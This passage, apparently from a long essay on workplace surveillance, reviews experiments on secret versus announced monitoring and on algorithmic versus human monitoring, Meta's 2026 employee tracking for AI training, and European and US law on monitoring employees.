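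Monitoring on a fixed, announced schedule has a practical weakness. If the clerk knows that the program takes a screenshot on the hour, her manager will learn mainly what she does on the hour. In the other condition, the second players never knew which rounds the first player would see. They cooperated in 71% of rounds when monitoring was infrequent and 83% when it was frequent, compared with 61% and 75% when checks were announced.

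In the study by Schweitzer and colleagues, every player knew that monitoring took place and how often to expect it. The study therefore did not test secrecy, and its results weaken one of the main arguments for secret monitoring. An employer who worries that staff will behave well only when watched needs checks that are hard to predict, but can still tell everyone that the checks exist. Keeping the whole system secret would add something only if people behaved even worse when they didn't suspect they were being watched, and the employer wanted to see that.

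Frequent unpredictable checks may have discouraged first players from passing money. When second players did not know which rounds were monitored, first players passed money in 94% of rounds with infrequent monitoring but only 80% with frequent monitoring. When the checks were announced, more frequent monitoring appeared to have the opposite effect, though that result was less certain. Each condition had only about 20 pairs, so a few unusually suspicious players could account for much of the difference.

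The game also measures the trust of the person doing the watching, not the clerk's trust in her employer. Nobody in the game had a reason to feel spied on, since both players had read the rules, which included the monitoring. The experiment had no group without monitoring, so the results can't show whether monitoring raised or lowered cooperation overall.

One finding may still carry over. Schweitzer and colleagues measured how each observed round affected the first player's willingness to trust in later unmonitored rounds. In the second study, each cooperative response raised the chance of passing money by about 4 percentage points and each uncooperative one lowered it by about 17, so one uncooperative response offset about four cooperative ones. The third study gave almost the same figures.

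### When secrecy is worth the risk

Disclosed monitoring may reduce someone's trust in the watcher immediately, while covert monitoring can't reduce it until that person discovers or suspects the monitoring. A watcher who cares only about keeping trust must therefore choose between a smaller loss now and a larger one that may never happen.

Suppose that a secretly monitored employee has a 10% chance of finding out each year. The chance that she finds out within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If disclosure would reduce her trust by a certain amount, it preserves more trust on average than secrecy when discovery would cause a loss of trust more than about 2.4 times as large (1 ÷ 0.41). This threshold depends heavily on the chance of discovery.

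| Chance of discovery each year | Chance over five years | How many times as costly discovery must be for disclosure to be better |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10.4 |
| 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 83% | 1.2 |

No experiment has measured this ratio in a workplace. Betrayal and cooperation have unequal effects in the trust game, which makes a ratio above 2.4 plausible, but those effects concern a stranger's behavior over a few rounds. There is also evidence that disclosure sometimes increases trust. Where it does, disclosure is better for trust than secrecy, however small the chance of discovery.

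The calculation treats each kind of damage as a single event. Secrecy looks better if employees resent disclosed monitoring every year but resent secret monitoring only from the year they discover it. With the same 10% annual chance of discovery, the employer could expect about 1.3 years of damage from discovery in a five-year period, compared with five years of milder damage from disclosure. Discovery would then have to do about 3.8 times as much damage per year as disclosure for the two to be equally harmful.

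But gossip makes discovery more likely. Suppose each person in an office of 20 has a 1% chance per year of noticing the program. If anyone who notices tells the others, the chance that the whole office knows within five years is about 63%, and the threshold falls to 1.6. An employer who considers each worker separately will badly underestimate the risk.

The chance of discovery also depends on what the watcher does with the information. A manager who never acts on the screenshots gives the clerk few clues. If he mentions the websites she visits, or disciplines her for how she spent an afternoon alone at home, she will soon work out where he got his information. Secret monitoring is therefore easiest to hide when it is least useful. The same is true when an AI company scans conversations. If the police visit a user because of what he wrote, he learns that somebody was reading his conversations,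 and so does everyone who later reads about the case.

People who have heard of employers monitoring in secret may also distrust an employer that doesn't, and an honest employer will find it hard to prove that it has no hidden program. An employer caught monitoring in secret bears only part of this harm, so even if it carefully weighed its own interests, it would choose secrecy too often.

The calculation covers only trust. It leaves out what secret monitoring might achieve, such as catching a thief, and the wrong that Benn thought it does to someone who never finds out. It also leaves out open monitoring's effects on behavior, some of which are unwelcome.

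### Why open monitoring can lead to more rule-breaking

In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Chase Thiel, a professor of business ethics at the University of Wyoming, reports a strong correlation between frequent monitoring and rule-breaking by workers, from arriving late to stealing. Employers often monitor people to stop theft and idleness, and telling staff about it ought to strengthen the deterrent. Thiel attributes the correlation to a loss of agency, because people who feel that someone else controls their behavior also feel less responsible for it.

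The correlation could also arise because employers with a theft problem install more cameras. Thiel and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which participants had an opportunity to cheat. According to the team's account in EQ Consultants' *monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, monitoring reduced people's sense of agency, which made them more likely to act against their own moral standards.

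Fair treatment weakened the effect. According to Advisory Board (2022), the researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received a promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. This test may partly measure retaliation, because people denied a promised reward have a reason to cheat whether or not they are monitored.

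Workplace monitoring differs from the trust game, in which people behaved much better when they knew that someone was watching. In the game, the other player saw the exact decision that mattered and could refuse to pass any more money. Workplace monitoring usually covers only some of what people do, which may be why the cheating seems to contradict the game's result. The screenshots could make the clerk avoid shopping sites but also make her less inclined to correct a mistake that the program would never detect. If both happen, the monitored figures will improve but her work as a whole will not, which would be consistent with the lack of any overall gain in performance. Siegel and colleagues found only a small correlation, .09, for counterproductive behavior.

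Thiel's explanation depends on people knowing about the monitoring, since they can hardly shift responsibility to a watcher they have never heard of. In this one respect, a secret program would do less harm than an open one while it stayed secret. If employees discovered it, they would learn both that their employer was monitoring them and that it had treated them unfairly, which the experiment suggests is the worst combination. The better remedy is to disclose the monitoring and treat people well in other respects, which an employer can do without losing the deterrent.

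### What people stop saying

Open monitoring can also make people hold back. Kalischko and Riedl conclude that it tends to improve performance on easy tasks and reduce it on complex or creative ones. People who feel observed may prefer safe answers to ones that might look foolish before they are finished, which would explain the pattern. The studies measured output, so they don't show which ideas people had but decided not to try.

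Self-censorship, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because someone might be watching, is hard to study because researchers have to detect something that did not happen. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the American government. Visits to those articles fell, and the longer-term trend also changed.

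Most of these readers had learned only that an official could look at their browsing, and had no reason to think that one had. Reading an encyclopedia is also an innocent activity. It is unclear from the drop who stayed away. They may have included idle browsers who lost nothing important, as well as students or voters who wanted to understand the news.

Penney's result complicates the idea that disclosing monitoring is what causes self-censorship. The American government had kept its surveillance programs secret, and reading on Wikipedia changed after they leaked. Secrecy may have postponed the effect, but it also meant that people learned about the surveillance from newspapers, in an alarming form and without a reliable account of its limits. A clear notice from the start might also have discouraged some reading, and it is impossible to tell from the Wikipedia figures whether it would have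 discouraged more than the leak did.

It is hard to find experiments that directly test whether people confide less in chatbots once they know that an employee may read what they write, even though AI companies are well placed to run them. A company could show a prominent explanation of its safety reviews to a random selection of users, leave the rest with the ordinary policy, and compare how often each group raised subjects such as drinking, debt or suicidal thoughts. Software that already sorts conversations into broad topics could do the counting without an employee opening anyone's account.

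Such an experiment would test Benn's factual assumption that people take an observer into account when they decide what to do. It would also show whether companies have a good reason to keep their notices vague when they fear losing frank conversations. If the two groups wrote about the same things, that fear would not be a good reason. If the informed group wrote much less about drinking and suicide, the company would have to find out whether those people had spoken to a doctor or a friend instead, or to nobody. The company would also have learned that many of its other users confided in the chatbot only because they did not know who could read their messages.

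## Being watched by an algorithm instead of a person

Benn thought that people who know they are being watched start to see themselves through the observer's eyes. This assumes that the observer has a point of view, and a program that scores a clerk's work may not have one. The clerk might find that a relief, or she might feel worse because a program can't understand why she spent an hour on one email. Psychologists have found evidence for both reactions.

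### A fake AI in a video call

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments, two of them on Zoom. In the first Zoom experiment, groups of students spent three minutes inventing themes for a theme park. The researchers told some groups that a research assistant would follow their work as it happened, and others that an AI would. In the AI groups, an ordinary Zoom account that the researchers had created and named "AI Technology Feed" joined the call. Afterward, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone, listing attractions for the park.

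Students who believed an AI was monitoring them listed 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 in the human-monitored group. That gap is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), so a student from the human-monitored group would list more than one from the AI group about 64% of the time. When the researchers invited comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 7% of the human-monitored group.

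The two conditions also differed in how the watcher behaved. The human assistant left the call and came back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account stayed on the call throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the next experiment, and the AI group still produced fewer ideas.

The table compares algorithmic monitoring with human monitoring in all four studies by Schlund and Zitek. Differences are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means the measure was lower under algorithmic monitoring.

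| Study | People | Situation | Perceived autonomy | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | Remembered being monitored | −0.32 | Desire to resist: 0.31 |
| 2 | 157 | Zoom task | Not measured | Number of ideas: −0.52 |
| 3 | 117 | Zoom task, conditions matched | −0.70 | Number of ideas: −0.43 |
| 4 | 422 | Imagined job, calls reviewed for evaluation | −0.30 | Intention to quit: 0.18 (could be chance) |
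| 4 | 392 | Imagined job, calls reviewed for development | 0.13 (could be chance) | Intention to quit: −0.13 (could be chance) |

Schlund and Zitek think that people expect a person watching them to understand what they are doing and make allowances for it, but expect software to take their behavior out of context. In their view, people monitored by software therefore feel safe only if they act in ways it can't misread. They quote a student in a news report who tried to sit like a mannequin during exams so that the monitoring software would not mistake a movement for cheating.

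In the third study, people who felt less autonomous criticized the monitoring more, but their lower autonomy did not explain why they listed fewer attractions. They may have listed fewer because they found the AI cold or distracting.

The fourth study varied the purpose of the monitoring. Evaluative monitoring informs judgments about a person, such as whether to promote or dismiss them, while developmental monitoring gives the person feedback to use as they see fit. The 814 participants imagined selling products by phone while an algorithm or a person analyzed a sample of their calls. Changing the purpose from evaluation to development raised perceived autonomy by 0.69 points on a seven-point scale when an algorithm did the analysis, but by only 0.18 when a person did.

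Schlund and Zitek give the example of a smartwatch that fails to count a bicycle ride. The wearer can ignore the mistake if they are using the watch to get fit, but not if their insurance discount depends on the count.

An employer could exploit this result by describing its monitoring as coaching and then using the data in appraisals. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if employees find out. The deception would also undermine any consent the clerk had given, because she would have agreed only to coaching.

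### Why some people prefer software

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after five experiments with 3,499 participants. In one, 215 business students compared two job offers with the same pay. Both companies required a badge that recorded how long employees sat at their desks and how much they talked in meetings. At one company an algorithm controlled the badge and nobody monitored it, while at the other a human resources analyst did. The students said they were more likely to accept the job with the algorithm, rating their likelihood at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 2.7 for the other job. They also worried less about how others would judge them there and expected more autonomy.

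Raveendhran and Fast also offered 117 undergraduates a choice that seemed to have real consequences. The students would take a test in a laboratory while an app tracked them, and they could choose whether an algorithm or an analyst operated the app. About 79% chose the algorithm.

People found tracking more acceptable when an algorithm replaced the human observer, but fewer than half liked it. In an experiment with 1,063 adults, 82% liked an imaginary workplace with no monitoring, compared with 47% when an algorithm tracked employees and about 41% when a person did. In another experiment, people who imagined wearing a smartwatch at work expected to feel judged even if only software analyzed the data. They rated the feeling 5.3 out of 7, compared with 5.8 if an analyst was involved.

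The questionnaires probably don't explain the disagreement about autonomy, because Schlund and Zitek adapted theirs from the one Raveendhran and Fast used. But autonomy may have several parts that software affects differently, as Lu (2026) argues in *The algorithmic management paradox*. For example, the clerk's program might spare her a manager looking over her shoulder but dictate how fast she has to work.

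### Purpose, and who sees the result

The findings may differ because the monitoring served different purposes. The business students' badge gave employees suggestions for improvement, so they may have thought of it as a coach. In the Zoom experiments, the supposed AI told people they were doing badly.

But Raveendhran and Fast tested purpose directly, and people preferred the algorithm whatever the purpose. They told some of 1,101 employed adults that data from a badge would be used only for their own development, and told the rest that their company would use it for business and personnel decisions. People accepted developmental tracking more readily. On a seven-point scale, the algorithm's advantage was 0.47 points for development and 0.32 for decisions, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment measured acceptance and motivation, not autonomy, so it doesn't directly contradict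 the fourth study by Schlund and Zitek, but it does make purpose an incomplete explanation.

The studies also differed in who would see the results. Raveendhran and Fast told people in the algorithm condition that "no humans view the data" and that reports would go directly to them. Participants were therefore choosing privacy from other people as well as a type of analyst. The students on Zoom did not have this privacy, because the AI account criticized each group in front of all its members.

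People seem to have two separate worries about monitoring. They fear that the watcher will think badly of them, which is worse with a person, and that the watcher will judge them inaccurately, which is worse with software. An algorithm that monitors a clerk and reports only to her relieves the first worry and makes the second fairly harmless, because she can disregard its mistakes. If it sends her score to the manager who decides her pay, a mistake could cost her money, and the manager may think less of her.

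This account fits most of the results, but people still preferred the algorithm when they read that their company would use the data for decisions. They had also read that no human would view the data, so they may not have imagined a manager acting on the score. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the data's purpose and its audience separately and measure both autonomy and acceptance.

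In most of the monitoring systems people encounter, a human may see some of the data. The clerk's manager reads her daily summary, and AI companies' employees read flagged conversations. If a notice mentions "automated systems" but not human reviewers, people could therefore accept monitoring that they might refuse if they knew who was reading. Raveendhran and Fast caution that people's relative comfort with software may lead them to accept very intrusive tracking.

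*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) tested whether human involvement might reassure people who mainly fear that software will misunderstand them, and found that it made almost no difference to expected job satisfaction. In late 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults read about an assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a safety system run by human supervisors, AI or both. Compared with human supervisors, AI alone lowered the job satisfaction that people expected the worker to feel by 0.15 standard deviations, and AI combined with human supervisors lowered it by 0.12. Respondents considered the AI systems just as effective but less respectful of privacy and dignity.

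These effects are small, and the respondents were guessing how an imaginary worker would feel. The results are still evidence against the common assumption that adding a human reviewer makes AI monitoring acceptable, especially since the monitoring was meant to prevent accidents, which is about as benign a purpose as an employer can have. One possible reason is that people see the combination as two watchers instead of one. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that clearer rules and procedures could help people see electronic monitoring as a substitute for human surveillance rather than an intensification of it.

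### When software sets the rules or grades the work

An employer can also let software make decisions about its staff. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, studied this in an online experiment with 244 pairs of players. One player in each pair was the worker, who earned points by dragging sliders to their exact midpoints. The other acted as the manager and earned the same amount for each slider the worker placed correctly. Before each of five 90-second rounds, either the manager or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum. A worker who missed the minimum earned nothing for that round. The algorithm chose at random, but the players didn't know that.

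Workers placed more sliders correctly when a human manager imposed a minimum than when the manager chose not to. A minimum imposed by an algorithm made no measurable difference, consistent with the pooled workplace studies that found no performance gain from electronic monitoring.

The difference between managers and algorithms is weaker than it sounds. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .058), and workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a manager or an algorithm had imposed it. Part of the difference came from rounds without a minimum, in which workers seem to have tried harder under the algorithm. Human managers also chose when to impose a minimum, so those rounds may have differed in other ways.

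Afterwards, each pair played a single round of a trust game similar to the one Schweitzer and colleagues used, in which the worker decided whether to send the manager any points. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, whether a manager or an algorithm had imposed it. The managers paired with an algorithm had no say in its decisions, yet workers seem to have trusted them less because of those decisions. An employer that leaves unpopular decisions to software may still be resented for them.

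In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's experiment, the computer counted the sliders in every round, so the experiment concerns who sets the rules rather than who watches. Its "algorithm" was also a virtual coin toss. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) used a working AI system with real money at stake in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024, they paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half the workers that a graduate student would grade their captions and the rest that ChatGPT would, and this was true in both cases. Each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a $1 bonus.

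Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions in less time. They pasted text into 20% of their captions, compared with 10% in the other group, which suggests that more of them used outside help, possibly from a chatbot. Both the AI and the human graders gave their captions lower marks than the other group's captions of the same length.

It is less clear whether their work was worse overall. ChatGPT gave the captions written for it lower average grades, but the human graders rated those captions slightly higher, apparently because they liked long captions and pasted text. People did work differently. The students came up with fewer ideas with the supposed AI on Zoom, while the caption writers wrote more for ChatGPT. Only the caption writers were competing for bonuses, which may explain some of the difference.

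Employers have a strong financial reason to accept such side effects. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and a day of programming to grade every caption with ChatGPT, and $6,480 to have three graduate students do it.

### Real jobs and newer systems

*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-wave survey of 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms. Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust and fairness and more concern about privacy. These attitudes helped predict whether workers intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

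The effects on trust and fairness were stronger among workers who felt that the surveillance took their behavior out of context. That supports Schlund and Zitek's explanation, in a group whose income depends on such systems. Repeated surveys partly indicate which attitudes came first, but they can't rule out that distrustful workers notice more surveillance. They also don't show whether the same people would have trusted a human supervisor more.

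The experiments were short. The Zoom tasks took minutes, and the caption writers worked for 75 minutes on average. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people tracked for a long time may stop paying attention to whether software or a person is doing it. Every participant either knew about the monitoring or had to imagine it, so the experiments didn't test whether discovering a secret algorithm would feel worse than discovering a secret human observer.

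Schlund and Zitek collected their data before ChatGPT became available, and Raveendhran and Fast published even earlier. Neither team's participants had much reason to think that software could understand what they were doing. Nikolova's study is recent but used written scenarios, and the ChatGPT grader saw only finished captions. No one seems to have published a version of the Zoom experiment in which a current language model follows the conversation and responds to what people say.

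A model that can take account of a joke or a slow start might reduce people's fear of being misunderstood, but it might also make them feel more judged. Raveendhran and Fast point out that people usually like technology with human features, but may object to those features when the technology is tracking them. A chatbot that can follow a man's account of his drinking is less likely than a keyword filter to misread it, but he may find it harder to believe that nobody is judging him.

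## Whether employees can refuse, and what control over monitoring changes

An employee can refuse monitoring, whether by software or by a person, only if her employer or the law lets her. In the United States, the law usually doesn't. European law protects her better, mostly by limiting what her employer may do, and it rarely requires her agreement. Experiments suggest that people object less to monitoring when they have some control over it, so it matters who can give them that control and whether they would dare to use it.

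### What the software records and infers

Office software can take screenshots, log keystrokes and mouse movements, and record phone calls. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report by the US Congress's auditors, also lists apps that track drivers and wearable devices that track warehouse workers. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers about such tools. About 90% of the American managers said their firms used software to monitor workers, compared with 67% in four European countries and 32% in Japan. The OECD also counted simple programs that log working hours, so these figures don't measure the spread of AI. But intrusive monitoring is common too, at least in America, where 55% of the firms in the survey monitored workers' conversations, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*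 by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD.

A productivity score inferred from a keystroke log can be wrong even when the log is accurate. Researchers told GAO that some programs don't count time spent reading, thinking or helping colleagues, and that call-center software that rates a worker's tone can penalize people with accents. If the insurance clerk spends an hour on the phone calming a customer, her program may report the hour as idle. This gives her a reason to refuse monitoring that has little to do with privacy. She wouldn't learn about this risk from a notice that lists only what the program records.

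### Meta's tracking program

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take some screenshots. The company explained that it was building AI agents to do office work and that its models needed examples of people using computers, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta said it would not use the data for anything else. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, Meta's head of technology, Andrew Bosworth, told staff there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop.

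In May the Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling described internal documents showing that the tool drew data from more than 200 apps and websites. It would also capture emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to Americans. Meta notified those colleagues, but they could avoid the tool only by no longer writing to people who had it. Meta said it would separate the data from employees' identities and so could not look up or delete any one person's records.

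By June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program, and Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a full exemption. The memo didn't specify who would qualify, but Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program* reports that only some remote workers could apply. Later that month Meta halted the program because, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta pauses employee activity tracking program over data security concerns* (2026), all of its staff had been able to open the sensitive data. The program was still suspended in September. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) adds that Meta said participation would be optional if the program returned.

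Meta told staff about the monitoring but for about two months gave them no way to refuse it. It then let them pause the recording, which helped at moments they could foresee, such as opening a bank statement. Pausing would have done little for an employee whose colleague unexpectedly wrote to her about an illness. The recording stopped because of a security failure.

Meta needed examples of people choosing from menus, but it didn't need them from any particular employee. Volunteers might have worked somewhat differently from their colleagues, but probably not in how they used a menu. Meta therefore could not argue, as a chatbot company can, that the people it most needed to monitor would be the first to opt out. It could also have paid people to provide such examples. Roytburg mentions reports that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real documents from earlier jobs. That raises other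 problems, but the contractors are at least free to refuse.

Employees also had reason to be careful about objecting. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in 2026, roughly 10% of its workforce, according to The Next Web. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures, or about 2% of the roughly 80,000 employees those figures imply. The signature count doesn't show how many of the other employees had no objection and how many objected but preferred not to sign.

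### Why European regulators distrust an employee's consent

European data-protection authorities concluded in 2017, through their joint advisory body WP29, that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". Employees depend on the employer for their income, so a manager's request carries a threat even if the manager intends none. To consent freely, employees should be confident that refusing will not harm their current or future employment, according to *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. An employer will find that hard to prove.

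The authorities accept an employee's consent when refusing has no adverse consequences. In their example, an employer lets a film crew into part of an office and gives anyone who doesn't want to appear an equivalent desk elsewhere. Few monitoring programs let employees refuse this freely, because an employer that wants to compare its staff's output has little use for a program that half of them have declined.

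An employer therefore usually needs another legal ground. The law firm Wikborg Rein explains that it can sometimes rely on the employment contract or on its own legitimate interests, provided the monitoring is strictly necessary and proportionate. Suppose the clerk's employer wants to stop customers' details from leaking:

1. It states that purpose, and does not later use the screenshots to rank its staff.
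2. It checks whether something less intrusive would work, such as logging who opens which customer file.
3. It weighs the remaining benefit against what the screenshots reveal about her, including whatever personal pages she opens at lunch.
4. It tells her what it records, why, and who will see it.
5. In many countries, it also consults the employees' representatives before it starts.

The clerk's employer would probably fail at the second or third step. The 2017 opinion specifically addressed working from home. *Data Protection Working Party adopts Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, a summary by the law firm RPC, reports that the opinion warned against software that logs keystrokes, captures screens or turns on webcams. The authorities thought an employer was very unlikely to have a legal ground for using such software, even for security.

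If the clerk's employer relied on consent, she could withdraw it at any time without giving a reason. If it relies on its legitimate interests instead, the GDPR gives her only a right to object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the employer may continue monitoring if it shows compelling reasons that override hers. In return, she gets limits on monitoring that apply even if she is too worried about her job to complain. That seems a good exchange for most employees, since a right to withdraw consent is of little use to someone who was afraid to refuse.

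Meta's program would have been subject to these rules in Europe. Paul and Sterling report that a lawyer at the campaign group NOYB doubted it could meet them, because employees had written their messages to do their jobs and she considered training an AI model incompatible with that purpose.

### Reading messages and hiding cameras

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, has also set limits on monitoring at work. Its two leading cases on the subject concern what an employer must tell employees beforehand.

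Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The employer's rules forbade personal use of its computers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week. When he denied having used the account privately, the employer produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée, and later dismissed him. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

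In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's private life. They had not established whether his employer had warned him in advance that it might monitor his messages and read their contents. He knew that personal use of work computers was banned, but that did not mean he knew he might be monitored. The judges said national courts should also consider how far the monitoring went, what justified it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and how it affected the employee. An employer's instructions, they wrote, "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". A warning is therefore necessary in such a case but not always sufficient, and the judges did not require the employee's consent.

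*López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) shows when an employer may monitor employees without warning them. The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona found that stock and takings didn't match, and in one month the gap exceeded €20,000. He installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones pointing at the tills, but told staff only about the visible ones. Over ten days the hidden cameras recorded employees taking goods or helping others to take them, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people.

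The Grand Chamber found no violation of the right to private life, by 14 votes to 3. The losses were serious, and the manager reasonably suspected that several employees were acting together, so warning any of them might have defeated the purpose of the filming. The cameras covered an area open to customers and ran for a short time, few people watched the footage, and the employer used it only to trace the losses. The judges added that the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough to justify secret filming.

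The result is close to the strong presumption against secrecy that Benn's argument supports, with an exception when the employer has a reason he can state and a judge can check. The exception would not help an employer who secretly took screenshots of the clerk's work because he vaguely suspected her of idling. She also works at home, where she can expect more privacy than at a supermarket till, and a program that runs every day has no natural end.

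### Telling without asking in the United States

American law leaves most decisions about monitoring to the employer. The federal Wiretap Act generally bans intercepting communications unless one party consents. GAO points out that the Act has exceptions for some business purposes and does not cover monitoring that intercepts no communication, such as the use of a tracking device. An employer that needs consent to record a call can often get it by making consent a condition of the job, a practice European regulators distrust.

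A few states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law, in force since May 2022, requires private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to give new employees written notice and obtain a signed or electronic acknowledgment. Connecticut and Delaware have similar, older laws. The acknowledgment confirms only that the employee received the notice. If she objects, none of these laws requires the employer to keep employing her without monitoring.

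New York's notice can also be very broad. The statute supplies wording that says monitoring may happen "at any and all times and by any lawful means". An employer can copy this into a form for new staff without mentioning screenshots, scores or who reads them. The form then discloses the monitoring but gives new employees almost no information that would help them decide whether to take the job.

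Connecticut lets employers skip the notice when they have reasonable grounds to believe that an employee is breaking the law or violating someone's legal rights, and that monitoring may produce evidence of it. Like *López Ribalda*, the exception requires a reason for secrecy. But the Spanish employer also had to show that its cameras were limited in place and time, which Connecticut's notice law does not require.

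### Bans that consent cannot lift

The European Union forbids some monitoring even if the worker agrees to it. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, so a call center may not use AI to judge from an agent's voice whether she is angry.

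According to the European Commission's guidance, software that infers emotion only from the words someone writes falls outside the ban. A language model that reads the clerk's emails and reports that she seems resentful may therefore be lawful under the AI Act, although the GDPR would still apply. This line is awkward because language models have made text easy to interpret, and an employer who wants to know which employees are unhappy may learn more from their messages than from their faces. The OECD also notes that many programs for managing workers don't use AI, so the act doesn't cover them.

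The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as couriers, drivers and freelance translators. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and they may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also describes workers' rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest those decisions.

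These workers have more to gain than most. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarizes a survey of Europeans who do professional work remotely through platforms. Three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds monitoring of their communications, and half monitoring of their screens.

But the directive has barely taken effect. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and only four of the 27 did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and Lithuania appears to be the fourth. A directive generally binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier there can't enforce these rights against a private platform.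 The clerk gains nothing from the directive even where it has become national law, because an insurance company is not a platform.

### What happens when people can stop the monitoring

Jeffrey Stanton and Janet Barnes-Farrell (1996) set up a laboratory to resemble an office and let some participants delay or block the electronic monitoring of their work. These participants felt more in control and did better at the task than those who could not. People who knew exactly when they were being monitored felt less in control than people who didn't. An icon that lights up whenever the program records, though accurate, could therefore make the clerk feel worse if she can do nothing about the recording.

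Elizabeth Douthitt and John Aiello (2001) distinguished having a say in how monitoring works from having the power to turn it off. The results were clearer for having a say, as participants who had a chance to give their views considered the procedure fairer. An employer could easily offer everyone that chance without giving up any data, but could also easily abuse it, because people may feel heard even when their views change nothing.

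Laurel McNall and Jeffrey Stanton (2011) studied devices that let an employer track where its staff go, even away from the office. They divided 208 college students into four groups, varying the purpose of the tracking and whether the employee could control the device. Students considered the monitoring fairer when the employee had control, apparently because it seemed less invasive. The purpose made no clear difference, whereas in Schlund and Zitek's experiments, an algorithm that gave feedback threatened people's autonomy much less than one that evaluated them. This may be because a good purpose does little to excuse tracking people's location in their own time. McNall and Stanton recommend giving employees "protected spaces" where they can avoid monitoring.

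Ravid and colleagues pooled studies of this kind in their 2020 analysis. The table shows the corrected correlations between employees' control over the methods or timing of monitoring and five outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | People | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work attitudes overall | 10 | 2,966 | .24 | .12 to .36 |
| Perceived fairness | 7 | 2,292 | .26 | .11 to .41 |
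| Feeling that privacy was invaded | 5 | 2,066 | −.15 | −.27 to −.03 |
| Job satisfaction | 3 | 377 | −.07 | −.46 to .33 |
| Performance overall | 3 | 375 | .06 | −.55 to .69 |

With a correlation of .26, someone with more control would consider the monitoring fairer than someone with less about 65% of the time. Control's effect on attitudes is the same size as transparency's, but it seems more dependable. Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between .03 and .45 in 80% of settings, whereas the range for transparency extends below zero.

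People with more control over monitoring also felt that it invaded their privacy less, but this was not clearly true of people who only knew more about it. This fits Benn's distinction, since people who can stop the monitoring can get a break from the burden of being watched. However, the evidence that control affects privacy more than explanation does is weak, because the confidence intervals for the two effects overlap considerably.

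The better performance that Stanton and Barnes-Farrell found remains uncertain. The pooled result for performance covers only three studies and 375 people, and it is compatible with a large benefit or a large loss. An employer should not expect a switch to raise output enough to cover its cost, though nothing here suggests that the cost would be high.

### Having a switch and using it

These results don't show whether people benefit from turning the monitoring off or from knowing that they could. Suppose an insurance company gives 100 randomly chosen clerks a working switch to turn off the monitoring, and gives another 100 no switch. Twenty of the first group use it. On a seven-point scale, the 100 clerks with a switch rate the monitoring an average of 0.3 points fairer than those without one.

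The average rating would rise by 0.3 points if the 20 people who used the switch raised their ratings by an average of 1.5 points (0.3 ÷ 0.2) and the other 80 didn't change theirs. It would rise by the same amount if having the switch reassured everyone and all 100 ratings rose by 0.3. Comparing the 20 with the other 80 wouldn't show which happened, because people who turn monitoring off probably disliked it more to begin with.

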